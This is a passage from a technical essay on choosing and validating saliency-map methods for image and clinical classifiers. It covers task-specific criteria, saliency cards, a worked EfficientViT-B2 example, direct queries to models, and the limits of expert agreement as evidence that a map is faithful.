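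Step 6 doesn't always require many images. At a pointing-game score of 0.90, the standard error is 0.03 with 100 images and about 0.01 with 1,000. A hundred annotated images are therefore enough to distinguish a score of 0.55 from one of 0.92, but far too few to distinguish 0.90 from 0.92.

### How the task changes the criteria

| Task | Question about the model | Criteria that matter most | Criterion that can mislead |
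|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What goes with the model's errors, and did the last change fix it? | Response to changes in the weights, speed | Plausibility |
| Showing a clinician a finding | Which part of this image produced this flag? | Dependence on the class, same map on every run, robustness | Sparseness |
| Auditing for shortcuts | Does the model use something it should ignore? | Success on planted shortcuts | Localization |
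| Telling a person what to change | Which way would the score move if this feature changed? | Correct direction, checked by running the model | Completeness |

Speed matters in debugging because developers often look at whole datasets. One researcher whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed computes a map for every input and then summarises the maps. At the speeds in the August 2026 benchmark, computing maps for 100,000 images would take 35 minutes with SmoothGrad and almost 13 days with Occlusion. Another researcher compares maps from different stages of training, so a method whose maps barely change when the weights do would be useless for that purpose. A third was happy to use a method that gives a different map on each run, because each run might reveal other evidence that the model could rely on.

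The radiologist in the same interviews had the opposite priorities and would not accept a map that changes from run to run, partly because other medical technology doesn't behave like that. The radiologist was also seriously concerned about settings that a software vendor might get wrong, but didn't care whether the map was concentrated on a few spots, since noise is familiar from medical imaging.

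Many programs also scale the colours of each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. A map with a top score of 0.02 then looks as intense as one with a top score of 0.9, and the radiologist can't see that the model found very little in the first image. A fixed colour scale avoids this if the scores are comparable between images.

Localization scores can mislead an audit, because a map that always marks the heart scores well even if the chest classifier relies on a hospital tag. An auditor should prefer a method that has found planted tags in networks of the same design. Some audits don't need a map. A fairness researcher in the interviews changes a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, and checks whether the model's decision stays the same.

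Telling a person what to change needs a direction. Bilodeau and colleagues define the simplest version of this task, usually called recourse, by comparing the average output just above the current value of a feature with the average just below it. Increasing feature $j$ is the right advice if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-j},X_j)\mid X_j\in[x_j,\,x_j+\delta]\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-j},X_j)\mid X_j\in[x_j-\delta,\,x_j]\big]$$

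where $x_{-j}$ stands for the other features, which keep their values, and $\delta$ is the largest change under consideration. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant with an income of 40,000 a certain chance of approval. The owner runs it with incomes of 36,000 and 38,000 and gets 0.30 and 0.34, then with 42,000 and 44,000 and gets 0.37 and 0.41. The averages are 0.32 below and 0.39 above, so a higher income would help.

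A positive Integrated Gradients score for income wouldn't establish this, because it would mean only that income had raised the model's output on the way from the baseline to 40,000. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, a baseline of average feature values generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values, although both were often close to guessing. They point out that a user can't know the right baseline in advance without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

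### Saliency cards

Steps 3 and 4 require facts about each method that are scattered across many papers. Boggust and colleagues designed saliency cards to collect these facts. A saliency card is a short, standard document about one method, similar to the model cards that many developers publish with their models. It covers ten attributes, derived from 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced saliency methods.

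The card opens with a summary of the algorithm, an example map and references. The writer then describes five attributes of how the method works, using the original paper and timing runs. For the other five, the writer lists published tests and their results, with a mark for pass, fail or inconclusive. Boggust and colleagues admit that these marks are partly subjective. For instance, if one method beats another on a test, it is not obvious whether the weaker method has failed, so the card also needs a written summary.

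Interview participants rated each attribute as essential, nice to have or unimportant, and the table shows how many gave each answer. The radiologist rated only five attributes (determinism, hyperparameter dependence, semantic directness, minimality and perceptual correspondence), so those rows cover nine people and the others cover eight.

| Attribute | What the card describes | Essential | Unimportant |
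|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same map | 3 | 1 |
| Hyperparameter dependence | Which settings the user must choose, and how much they matter | 3 | 0 |
| Model agnosticism | How much access to the model the method needs | 3 | 2 |
| Computational efficiency | How long one map takes | 2 | 5 |
| Semantic directness | How easy it is to explain what a score means | 2 | 4 |
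| Input sensitivity | Whether the map responds to input changes that affect the output, and only to those | 5 | 2 |
| Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the class it explains | 5 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model does | 6 | 1 |
| Minimality | Whether the map leaves out unnecessary features | 2 | 4 |
| Perceptual correspondence | Whether what people see in the map matches the scores | 3 | 3 |

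Eight of the ten attributes were essential to at least one person and unimportant to another, usually for practical reasons. A computational biologist needed minimality because colleagues would otherwise have to interpret hundreds of amino acids by hand. A developer of saliency methods preferred maps that weren't minimal, because a map of only the necessary features could leave out a spurious one. The developer studies a few maps closely, so the extra detail adds little work.

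With the cards, participants who had previously chosen methods by popularity took a few minutes to pick one that suited their priorities. Nobody tested the chosen methods on the participants' tasks, so the interviews don't show that these choices were better. The researchers were also evaluating their own design, and four of the nine participants came from their professional network.

A more serious limitation for an owner is that cards describe a method in general. The comparison Boggust and colleagues publish with the cards lists a convolutional layer as a requirement for Grad-CAM. Someone who took this literally would reject Grad-CAM for a standard vision transformer, where it localizes well. If the entry instead allowed any grid of features, Grad-CAM would qualify for EfficientViT, where it fails. The card's test results also come from other people's models. One participant wanted to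 see the metrics computed for their use case, and some discussed a tool that would fill in a card from the user's own model and data.

The cards also include only tests reported in the literature, so a blank can mean that nobody ran the test. Integrated Gradients, for example, has far more input-sensitivity tests on its card than Grad-CAM does. The computational biologist also questioned the model-sensitivity tests, because randomizing a redundant layer may not change what the model does. Still, a card is a quick way to rule methods out. None of the eleven methods that Boggust and colleagues compared was both fast and able to work from predictions alone, so an owner who needs both can quickly see that they will have to compromise on one.

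### An EfficientViT-B2 classifier with 100 milliseconds per map

Suppose a warehouse uses EfficientViT-B2 to recognise objects in camera images. When the classifier raises an alert, an employee uses a heatmap to decide where to look first. The heatmap must show which part of the image produced the alert, and it must appear within 100 milliseconds. The owner has full access to the model.

Nishankar and colleagues tested this network on photographs of objects, so their results are a reasonable starting point. Attention rollout and AttnLRP don't fit the architecture, and Integrated Gradients, RISE, LIME and Occlusion take too long, which leaves seven methods. The times are averages over all eight models in the benchmark. Lower values are better for time and max-sensitivity.

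| Method | Time (ms) | Pointing game | Energy version | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 31.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.930 | 0.156 |
| Gradient × input | 22.1 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.061 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.299 | 0.085 |
| VarGrad | 40.4 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.743 | 0.031 |
| Expected Gradients | 32.7 | 0.84 | not reported | 1.120 | 0.060 |
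| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.700 | 0.114 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.0 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 1.677 | 0.047 |

If the owner has set the pointing-game minimum at 0.75, well above the 0.61 of a random point, the gradient, gradient × input and both versions of Grad-CAM fail. Expected Gradients passes, but SmoothGrad beats it on every measure in the table with a value for both. Expected Gradients does better only on sparseness, which matters little here, and on faithfulness correlation, which couldn't distinguish between the methods in this benchmark. That leaves SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

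Rejecting Grad-CAM for poor localization assumes that the model relies on the object, which is probably true here. SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Occlusion all peak inside the object's box in at least 88% of the images, and LIME and Occlusion use only the model's outputs. If the model relied mostly on the background, LIME and Occlusion should peak there instead.

Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimate, however, is 0.114, higher than that of either finalist. The metric is too noisy to overturn the localization result, but the discrepancy is a good reason to run a known-answer test. The owner could retrain a copy of the network so that a small coloured sticker decides the label, confirm that the predictions follow the sticker, and see which methods mark it. If Grad-CAM missed the sticker, the model's use of the background could not explain the miss.

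#### SmoothGrad or VarGrad

SmoothGrad is more stable than VarGrad, with a max-sensitivity of 0.30 compared with 0.74. VarGrad puts more of its total score on the object, 57% compared with 45% for SmoothGrad. A random map would put 18% there.

The trade-off between SmoothGrad's robustness and VarGrad's localization is likely to be real, although Nishankar and colleagues' significance test doesn't separate the two methods on robustness. Their average robustness ranks over the eight models are 2.6 for SmoothGrad and 6.9 for VarGrad, a difference of 4.3, and the threshold for significance is 5.34. That threshold is strict because it accounts for comparisons between every pair of the eleven methods. SmoothGrad was more robust than VarGrad on all eight models. If the two were equally robust and the models independent, one of them would win all eight comparisons only once in 128 times. On localization,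 VarGrad has the higher energy score on seven models and ties on ViT-B/16. Picking out this pair after seeing the data makes the trade-off look somewhat more certain than it is.

For the warehouse, VarGrad is the better choice on these figures because the employee uses the heatmap to find the object. SmoothGrad would be better if the system displayed a heatmap for every frame of a video. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a heatmap that jumps around would suggest that the classifier keeps relying on different parts of the image.

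What the user wants to know can also determine the method before any metrics are compared. SmoothGrad is the better choice for finding which pixels the score is sensitive to, even though it localizes less well, because VarGrad shows only where that sensitivity varies. SmoothGrad can also keep the sign of the gradient, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. VarGrad can't show this because a variance is never negative.

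The owner should time both methods before deciding. Boggust and colleagues found that SmoothGrad takes about 20 times as long as a plain gradient at its default settings. A plain gradient took roughly 10 milliseconds on their ResNet-50, so SmoothGrad would take around 200 milliseconds and exceed the limit. The benchmark's 21 milliseconds may reflect fewer noisy copies, or copies that the hardware processed together. Using fewer copies saves time but makes the map noisier, so the owner would have to measure robustness again.

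The time limit rules out four slow methods, but only RISE would improve the warehouse's options. SmoothGrad beats the other three, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Occlusion, in the pointing game and on both max-sensitivity and faithfulness estimate. RISE has a max-sensitivity of 0.22 and a faithfulness estimate of 0.151, both better than SmoothGrad's, and its pointing-game score of 0.78 just passes the minimum. It would be a third candidate if the limit were 700 milliseconds per map.

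### Using one default

The procedure takes work, so an owner may reasonably want a single method that is usually good enough. Klein and colleagues chose Expected Gradients as their starting point partly because its settings have little effect on its results. For localization on vision transformers, except those with linear attention, Nishankar and colleagues call Grad-CAM a strong default that needs little compute. They would use attention rollout only when stability matters more than precision.

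These defaults are sensible places to start, but they can fail, as the warehouse example shows. SmoothGrad suits that task better than Expected Gradients, and Grad-CAM falls under the linear-attention exception. An owner who knew only that Grad-CAM is a good default for transformers would have displayed maps that point at the object less often than chance.

A default method is most useful when a mistake does little harm, such as when a developer uses maps to get ideas and will check those ideas by other means. It also makes maps from different teams easier to compare. When a radiologist will see a map next to every flag, it is worth spending an afternoon on known-answer tests to choose the method.

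### Showing several maps

Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report more than one method. Klein and colleagues similarly suggest using several SHAP methods rather than choosing one and expecting the others to give similar results. This is good advice for researchers, because comparing methods shows when a conclusion depends on the method.

However, agreement between maps is weaker evidence than it looks. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the same features, so on EfficientViT-B2 they would probably agree while both missed the object. Two maps can also disagree when both are correct. In the earlier example $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, the gradient gives each feature 0 and Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5.

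Interpreting several maps together also takes more work, and Boggust and colleagues note that it may take too long in clinical diagnosis. A radiologist with three conflicting maps and no rule for choosing between them can pick the one that fits her first impression. If a screen shows two maps, each should have a label stating what it shows, such as "what the score is most sensitive to" and "what raised the score above average".

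### Averaging maps

Averaging works well when the maps are noisy estimates of the same thing, such as RISE maps from independent runs with different random masks. Averaging four of these maps halves the random error but takes four times as much computation. Results from Grad-CAM and its relatives vary a lot between architectures. Klein and colleagues recommend averaging these methods' maps across several hidden layers to make them more robust, but warn that the result can be less localized.

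An average over different methods is harder to interpret. In the example above, the average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25, which is neither the sensitivity of the score to the feature nor the feature's share of the score. The methods also produce values in different units, so the owner has to rescale them before averaging, and the rescaling determines how much each method counts.

Nor does averaging avoid the trade-off in the warehouse. If the owner scales each SmoothGrad and VarGrad map to a total of 1 and averages them, the energy score of the combined map is exactly halfway between the two:

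$$\frac{0.45+0.57}{2}=0.51$$

The combined map localizes worse than VarGrad alone. It might be more stable, but only a test would show by how much, and computing the map takes as long as running both methods.

### Doing without a saliency map

Casper, who led the hidden-trigger comparison, argues that even accurate saliency maps have little practical use. They only show which features the model attends to in individual inputs, so they can't help an engineer predict what the model will do on very different inputs. The engineer could also learn whatever the maps reveal about the inputs at hand by looking at how the model handles test examples and which features go with which outputs. In 2023 Casper knew of no study comparing saliency methods with this simpler approach.

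This is a strong argument about finding unknown problems. It is consistent with the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, in which saliency maps didn't reliably reveal a shortcut that the user had no reason to suspect.

Sorting test images by prediction is weaker when two features always occur together. Suppose every test X-ray with an enlarged heart also carries the same hospital's tag. Sorting can't show whether the classifier uses the heart or the tag, because the same images have both. A faithful saliency map of one X-ray could show which it uses. Running the classifier once on an X-ray with the tag painted over could also show this, but somebody would first have to suspect the tag.

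Casper himself gives one example of researchers learning something new about a model from saliency maps. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had people search for texts that would fool a language classifier. Scores for individual words showed them where to edit a text to make it more misleading. The method worked, but it took a lot of human effort and covered only texts close to the starting point. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to scale. The example still shows that a map can be useful without being the final evidence, because people checked each edit by running the classifier on the edited text.

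Cardozo and colleagues' shortcut detector showed that saliency maps contain information people overlook, but this is little help to an owner who has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it.

#### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then looking for a method that solves it directly. The main alternative to saliency methods is running the model on altered inputs. The amount of computation needed depends on how many alterations the model's owner has to consider.

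The possible changes to a protein are easy to count because each position in the sequence holds one of 20 amino acids. Boggust and colleagues mention biological models whose inputs are only nine amino acids long. There are $9\times19=171$ ways to change one amino acid in such an input, so 171 runs of the model give the exact effect of each change, and a saliency map adds little. For a sequence of 300, testing all the single changes takes 5,700 runs, which is still manageable, but testing all the changes to two positions at once takes about 16 million. The researcher then has to choose which pairs to try, and a saliency map is one way to shortlist them.

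The same approach works for images. The owner of the chest classifier could take the five regions that a saliency map marks most strongly and run the model with every combination of them visible or hidden, which takes $2^5=32$ runs. The results show whether any single region is necessary for the flag and whether two regions can replace each other. They also give the five regions' exact Shapley values for the chosen replacement of hidden regions.

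A poor map would make this search less efficient, but the owner might notice. If hiding all five regions barely changes the score, the map has missed the evidence. The result depends on what replaces the hidden regions, so the check is worth repeating with a second replacement, such as a blurred patch instead of a grey one. The check also can't find a region outside the shortlist that could have kept the score high on its own, unless the owner also runs the model with everything hidden except the five regions.

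Some methods fall between a saliency map and a direct query to the model. Sufficient input subsets (SIS) searches for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the model to make the same confident prediction. The result is easy to explain and directly answers a question about the model. In Boggust and colleagues' timing test, the original version was impractically slow, and a faster version that uses gradients took on the order of ten seconds per image, which is too slow for the warehouse but not for an audit of a few hundred cases. Bilodeau and colleagues list several related methods that search for the most influential mask, and note that nobody has yet proved when these are reliable.

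## What expert agreement with a saliency map shows

Developers of medical AI often add expert validation to their computational tests. They ask domain experts whether the saliency maps look correct, or compare the maps with regions that experts have marked. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the hope behind this validation, which is that a heatmap will let physicians see whether a model relies on the areas they would use themselves or on irrelevant ones.

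Expert validation measures whether a saliency map is plausible, but a plausible map may or may not be faithful to the model. For example, if a classifier detects lesions, experts may find a map that highlights the lesion plausible whether the classifier uses the lesion or a shortcut such as a hospital tag.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the lesion | Marks the lesion and looks right | Marks something else and looks wrong |
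| Model uses the tag | Marks the tag and looks wrong | Can mark the lesion and look right |

The expert can judge only whether the map looks right. A map that highlights the lesion may mean that the model uses the lesion, but an unfaithful map could look the same while the model relies on a tag in the image. When the map looks wrong, the fault may lie with either the model or the map.

Experts can miss some shortcuts even when the saliency map is faithful. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier could learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. A faithful Grad-CAM map would then highlight a blurry area on the correct side of the chest, where a radiologist expects it.

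### How much an approval is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how little one approval can prove. Suppose 20% of classifiers of some kind rely on a shortcut. Their maps land on the lesion 60% of the time, compared with 80% for classifiers without a shortcut. The expert approves every map that lands on the lesion and rejects the rest. For 1,000 classifiers with one map each, the counts are:

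| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Shortcut | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 classifiers with an approved map, 120 (about 16%) use a shortcut, compared with 20% of all the classifiers. Among the 240 with a rejected map, 80 (33%) use one.

The same calculation in odds makes it clear which number matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{no shortcut}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.19$$

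The last fraction compares how often the expert approves maps from the two kinds of classifier. If only 10% of the maps from shortcut classifiers landed on the lesion, one approval would lower the chance of a shortcut to 3%. Because the expert in the example never misjudges where the lesion is, the value of an approval depends on how rarely the saliency method highlights the lesion for a shortcut classifier.

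How much additional maps help depends on whether the maps from one classifier vary independently. If each map from a shortcut classifier independently has a 60% chance of landing on the lesion, ten approvals in a row reduce the chance of a shortcut to 1.4%. But if 60% of shortcut classifiers and 80% of sound ones produce maps that always land on the lesion, approvals after the first add no information, and the chance stays at 16%. An owner with a single classifier can't tell which case applies without testing other models that have known shortcuts.

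*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* calls the match between Grad-CAM maps and known signs of cancer "compelling evidence" that the model learned real disease patterns and doesn't rely on artefacts. Even a good match couldn't establish that, and the measured match was poor. The maps' average overlap with the experts' lesion outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.08. If two regions of equal size overlap that much, they share only about 15% of each region's area.

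### Chest X-rays marked by radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) set the human standard that later chest X-ray studies use. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding on 902 X-rays from 700 patients, according to *SHAMSUL* (2023). Three other radiologists then also marked findings. Comparing their marks with the first pair's outlines shows how well people do on the same task, as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains.

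Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on several networks. Grad-CAM generally localized findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM localized better when the model was more confident.

More recently, Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 520 findings on the same X-rays. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

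When a saliency map misses the region an expert marked, the miss doesn't show whether the model or the map is at fault. With Grad-CAM, even the position of the peak is hard to interpret. Each cell in the final convolutional layer's grid depends on a large part of the X-ray, so a peak in one cell doesn't show which pixels supplied the evidence.

Hits are ambiguous too, because many findings nearly always appear in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the bright part of each map and comparing it with three control boxes of the same size. One was shifted from the original position, one was placed at random, and one was placed in the centre of the image. A map had to beat the best of the three.

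Qiu applied this test to Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM). On one collection of X-rays, the two methods beat the controls for two to four of seven findings, depending on the method and the setting. On the X-rays from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, they beat the controls for two of eight findings. Three radiologists beat the controls for four to seven findings, so the test is hard but can be passed.

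For an enlarged heart, a control box met the overlap criterion every time. Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 96.4% for the same finding on X-rays from the same hospital. They used a different measure, but the heart's fixed position probably explains much of that figure. A radiologist reviewing those maps would have found nearly all of them correct.

Qiu also built a method called PACE, which multiplies the classifier's own map by a second map from a separate network trained without disease labels. The second map marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. In an exploratory analysis, PACE improved strict overlap with the radiologists' boxes on both collections. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu hid patches and measured the effect on the classifier. This is expected, because the second map contains no information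 about the classifier.

The overlap result needs some caution because Qiu designed PACE on the same boxes used to score it, and PACE's advantage depends on the method for turning a map into a box. But the example shows why a developer who picks the map radiologists like best can end up with a worse explanation of the model.

### How much experts agree with each other

Agreement with experts is an unreliable standard if the experts disagree among themselves, and small favourable studies can hide such disagreement. In *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022), two radiologists drew a box around the most important region in each of ten chest X-rays, with 90 seconds per image. Their boxes agreed closely with each other and, with one exception, with the model's attention maps. Ten images are too few to show how often such maps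 mislead. The study in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* was much larger, with three radiologists and 912 CT images. The Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with the marked lesions, and their peaks fell on the lesion 91% of the time. This is strong evidence that the maps are plausible on those scans, but it doesn't show whether a model relying on a shortcut would have produced similar maps.

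Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, report far less agreement. They trained a network to detect a group of muscle diseases on MRI scans, and it classified about 95% of images correctly in cross-validation. A senior radiologist had outlined the abnormal muscle on five images. Seven other radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, marked the same images and commented on the saliency maps.

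The table gives the share of each map's total score that falls inside the marked region, a metric also called the energy-based pointing game.

| Map | Senior radiologist's region | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

Map 5 looks either excellent or completely wrong, depending on whose marks serve as the reference. Each of the five maps gets its highest figure when compared with the same radiologist's marks. Less than half of the area this radiologist marked lay inside the senior radiologist's outline, the lowest share of the seven, so the marks were probably large. A large region contains more of any map's score, regardless of the map's quality.

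The radiologists complained that the maps were too broad and marked irrelevant areas, and none agreed that the maps avoided misleading regions. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their criticism of the maps is consistent with the deletion test, in which blurring the highest-scoring pixels first had almost the same effect as blurring the lowest-scoring ones first. These results don't show whether the model deserved their distrust, because its accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut and the maps are too uninformative to reveal one.

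#### Four specialists and fifty patients

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked four specialists with at least ten years of experience to compare written explanations. A language model wrote two explanations for each of 50 patients, based on an analysis of a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. One explanation used the measurements that scored highest under Integrated Gradients. The other used "concepts", groups of related measurements over a period of time that Yeo and colleagues' method had found inside the network. Because the specialists compared texts, the results may not carry over to heatmaps.

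The two explanations appeared in random order, and the specialists didn't know which method each text was based on when they answered the first two questions. The counts below give the majority verdict for each patient.

| Which explanation is better at... | Concepts | Integrated Gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Helping to decide what to do next | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
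| Reporting its source analysis faithfully | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between several raters on individual cases, after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The panel as a whole clearly preferred concepts on the first question, but one specialist's answer for a given patient barely helped predict a colleague's answer for that patient.

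Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to ties. On the third question, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none a tie. They also report that when two specialists both chose a side on the first question, the two agreed 68% of the time. But raters who chose at random, with these specialists' overall preferences, would have agreed about 64% of the time, so ties can't be the whole explanation. The result supports a general preference for one kind of text, but it doesn't justify certifying an individual explanation as correct.

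A further experiment suggests much of the preference came from wording. Yeo and colleagues had a second language model judge the same kind of comparison, and it favoured concepts over Integrated Gradients by 33 to 15 on the first question. When the names and descriptions of the concepts were removed from the writer's input, the score was 24 to 23. When the writer could first group the Integrated Gradients measurements into concepts of its own, the judge favoured Integrated Gradients by 39 to 11. The network being explained was the same throughout. The judge's verdicts on individual cases hardly matched the specialists', so this is only indirect evidence about clinicians. Still, Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent medical explanation from any source.

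### Training a model to match the experts

If experts know which parts of an image a model should use, a developer can try to train the model to use them. During training, the software computes a saliency map for each image and penalises the network when the map falls outside the region an expert has marked. The maps will probably improve, but it is harder to tell whether the network also changes the evidence it uses.

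Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, a paper from May, trained 224 versions of DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. They covered seven findings and varied both the strength and the form of the penalty. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i}H_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i}H_i}\right)$$

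where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, $m_i$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and $H_i$ is 1 for the top half of the Grad-CAM cells and 0 for the others. With the best-performing form of the penalty, the maps became more concentrated in the boxes. Median accuracy hardly changed as the penalty grew stronger, although the average fell slightly.

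The formula's details are puzzling. If the boxes cover 10% of the grid, at most a fifth of the top half of the cells can lie inside them, so the penalty can't fall below 0.8 however good the map is. Faruqui and Dubey also report the fraction in the formula as one of their measures, and it got worse as $\alpha$ increased. Because $H_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, the formula as printed provides no useful gradient for training, so the software presumably used a smoother version.

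Faruqui and Dubey call the improvement "spatial faithfulness", but they measured agreement with radiologists' boxes. They planted no shortcut and didn't test whether the retrained networks relied on different evidence. Similar accuracy is compatible with the networks relying on the same evidence as before. A network can satisfy the penalty by moving information within the last grid, since each cell can draw on distant parts of the image. A tag in the corner could then influence the score through a cell over the lung, and Grad-CAM would mark the lung.

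#### A test with known shortcuts

In a November paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the missing test. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In most training images, they added a clue unrelated to the garment's shape: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. At test time, they broke the link between the clue and the label.

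They compared two ways of using the garment's outline, which stands in for the expert's region. One constrains the map, either by penalising scores outside the outline or by pushing the map to match it. The other edits the training images, for example by removing everything except the garment. The figures below are the largest average gains, in percentage points.

| Use of the marked region | Gain in accuracy once the clue is useless | Effect on the maps |
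|---|---|---|
| Constrain the map | 1.6 | Up to 14 points more of the score on the garment |
| Edit the training images | 4.8 | Smaller and less consistent gains |

The constraints mostly changed the saliency map. The accuracy gains may also be slightly inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the same test images on which they report accuracy.

They tested behaviour more directly by showing the networks images with only the garment and images with only the clue. Training on the isolated garment shifted the networks most reliably towards using the garment when the clue was a corner square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the garment and so remains when the garment is cut out.

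The maps improved most under the plain gradient, which was used in training, and under SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are closely related to it. On the same networks, the gains under occlusion, LIME and SHAP were weaker and less regular. If the networks had simply switched to relying on the garment, the improvement should have been clearer under these methods too. An owner whose model has had this kind of training should therefore check the model with a method from a different family than the one used in training.

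Better-looking maps weren't reliably more faithful either. In one case with a corner square, combined training improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the maps onto the garment, but the maps did worse on a deletion-type test. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour. The alternative without this training could score well on the test because its maps marked the square the network was using.

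These are small synthetic images, and a real hospital tag may behave differently. But the results matter for the earlier calculation. If training on marked regions raises the share of shortcut classifiers whose maps land on the lesion from 60% to 80%, approval is no longer evidence against a shortcut, and the chance of one stays at 20% however many experts approve.

### What experts can contribute

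Experts have knowledge that no metric captures. A radiologist can recognise a hospital tag, a chest drain or a badly positioned patient, where a developer may see only a bright patch near the edge of a map. An expert's feedback is therefore far more useful when it identifies a specific problem than when it only rejects the map.

Suppose the shortcut in the invented example is a tag, and that 30% of the maps from shortcut classifiers highlight the tag while 10% highlight some other irrelevant place. For sound classifiers, the figures are 1% and 19%. Among 1,000 classifiers, 60 with the shortcut and 8 without it then have a map that highlights the tag, so seeing such a map raises the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 88%. Seeing a map that highlights some other irrelevant place lowers it to 12%. Both maps look wrong, so an expert can tell them apart only by identifying what each one highlights.

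The 1% has to be measured, though. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that didn't use it. If 10% of the sound classifiers' maps landed on the tag, the chance of a shortcut would be 43%, which is still a good reason to paint over the tag and run the classifier again.

Many tests that don't depend on experts' approval still need experts to define the relevant region. In a deletion test, for example, a tester can hide the lesion a radiologist has outlined and check whether the model's score falls. This doesn't require a saliency map. In engineering, physics can sometimes supply the region instead. Talies and colleagues calculated the stress around the tip of a crack and used the result as the target for a model's maps. Dembinsky and colleagues, who cite this work, think that matching a map to a target works better when the target has a causal basis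 like this than when it is where a person would look.

Only a map's users can judge whether it is useful. The radiologists in the myopathy study noticed that the colour scale seemed misaligned and that some maps lacked the left-right symmetry they expected. Some also valued a map for highlighting the healthier muscle, because it helped them recognise the diseased part, although this would lower the map's score for overlap with the lesion. These judgements are good reasons to redesign a display, whether or not the map is faithful.

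### A sounder way to ask experts

A study could measure the two rates in the calculation, 80% and 60%. Neither Abbaspour Onari and colleagues nor Yeo and colleagues could, because they showed their experts no planted errors and no control maps. A study that included both would mix four kinds of map in random order.

| Map the expert sees | What its approval rate measures |
|---|---|
| Real map from a classifier without the planted shortcut | How often a sound classifier looks sound |
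| Real map from a classifier with the planted shortcut | How often the map hides the shortcut |
| Map from a copy of the network with random weights | How often a map looks right when the network has learned nothing |
| Map from another patient with the same finding | How far the usual position of the finding is enough |

The experts shouldn't know which kind of map they are looking at, which method produced it or what the developers hope to find. They should mark the finding themselves before they see any map, because a heatmap can influence where they look. Even the name of a finding can influence them, and Qiu notes that in one widely used chest X-ray collection, the radiologist who drew each box had first seen the name, taken automatically from the written report.

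It also helps to ask raters separately where the finding is, what the map has marked and whether the map would help them, because a single rating from 1 to 5 blends three different answers. An option such as "can't tell" needs a clear definition, or raters will use it in different ways, as the specialists did in the intensive-care study.

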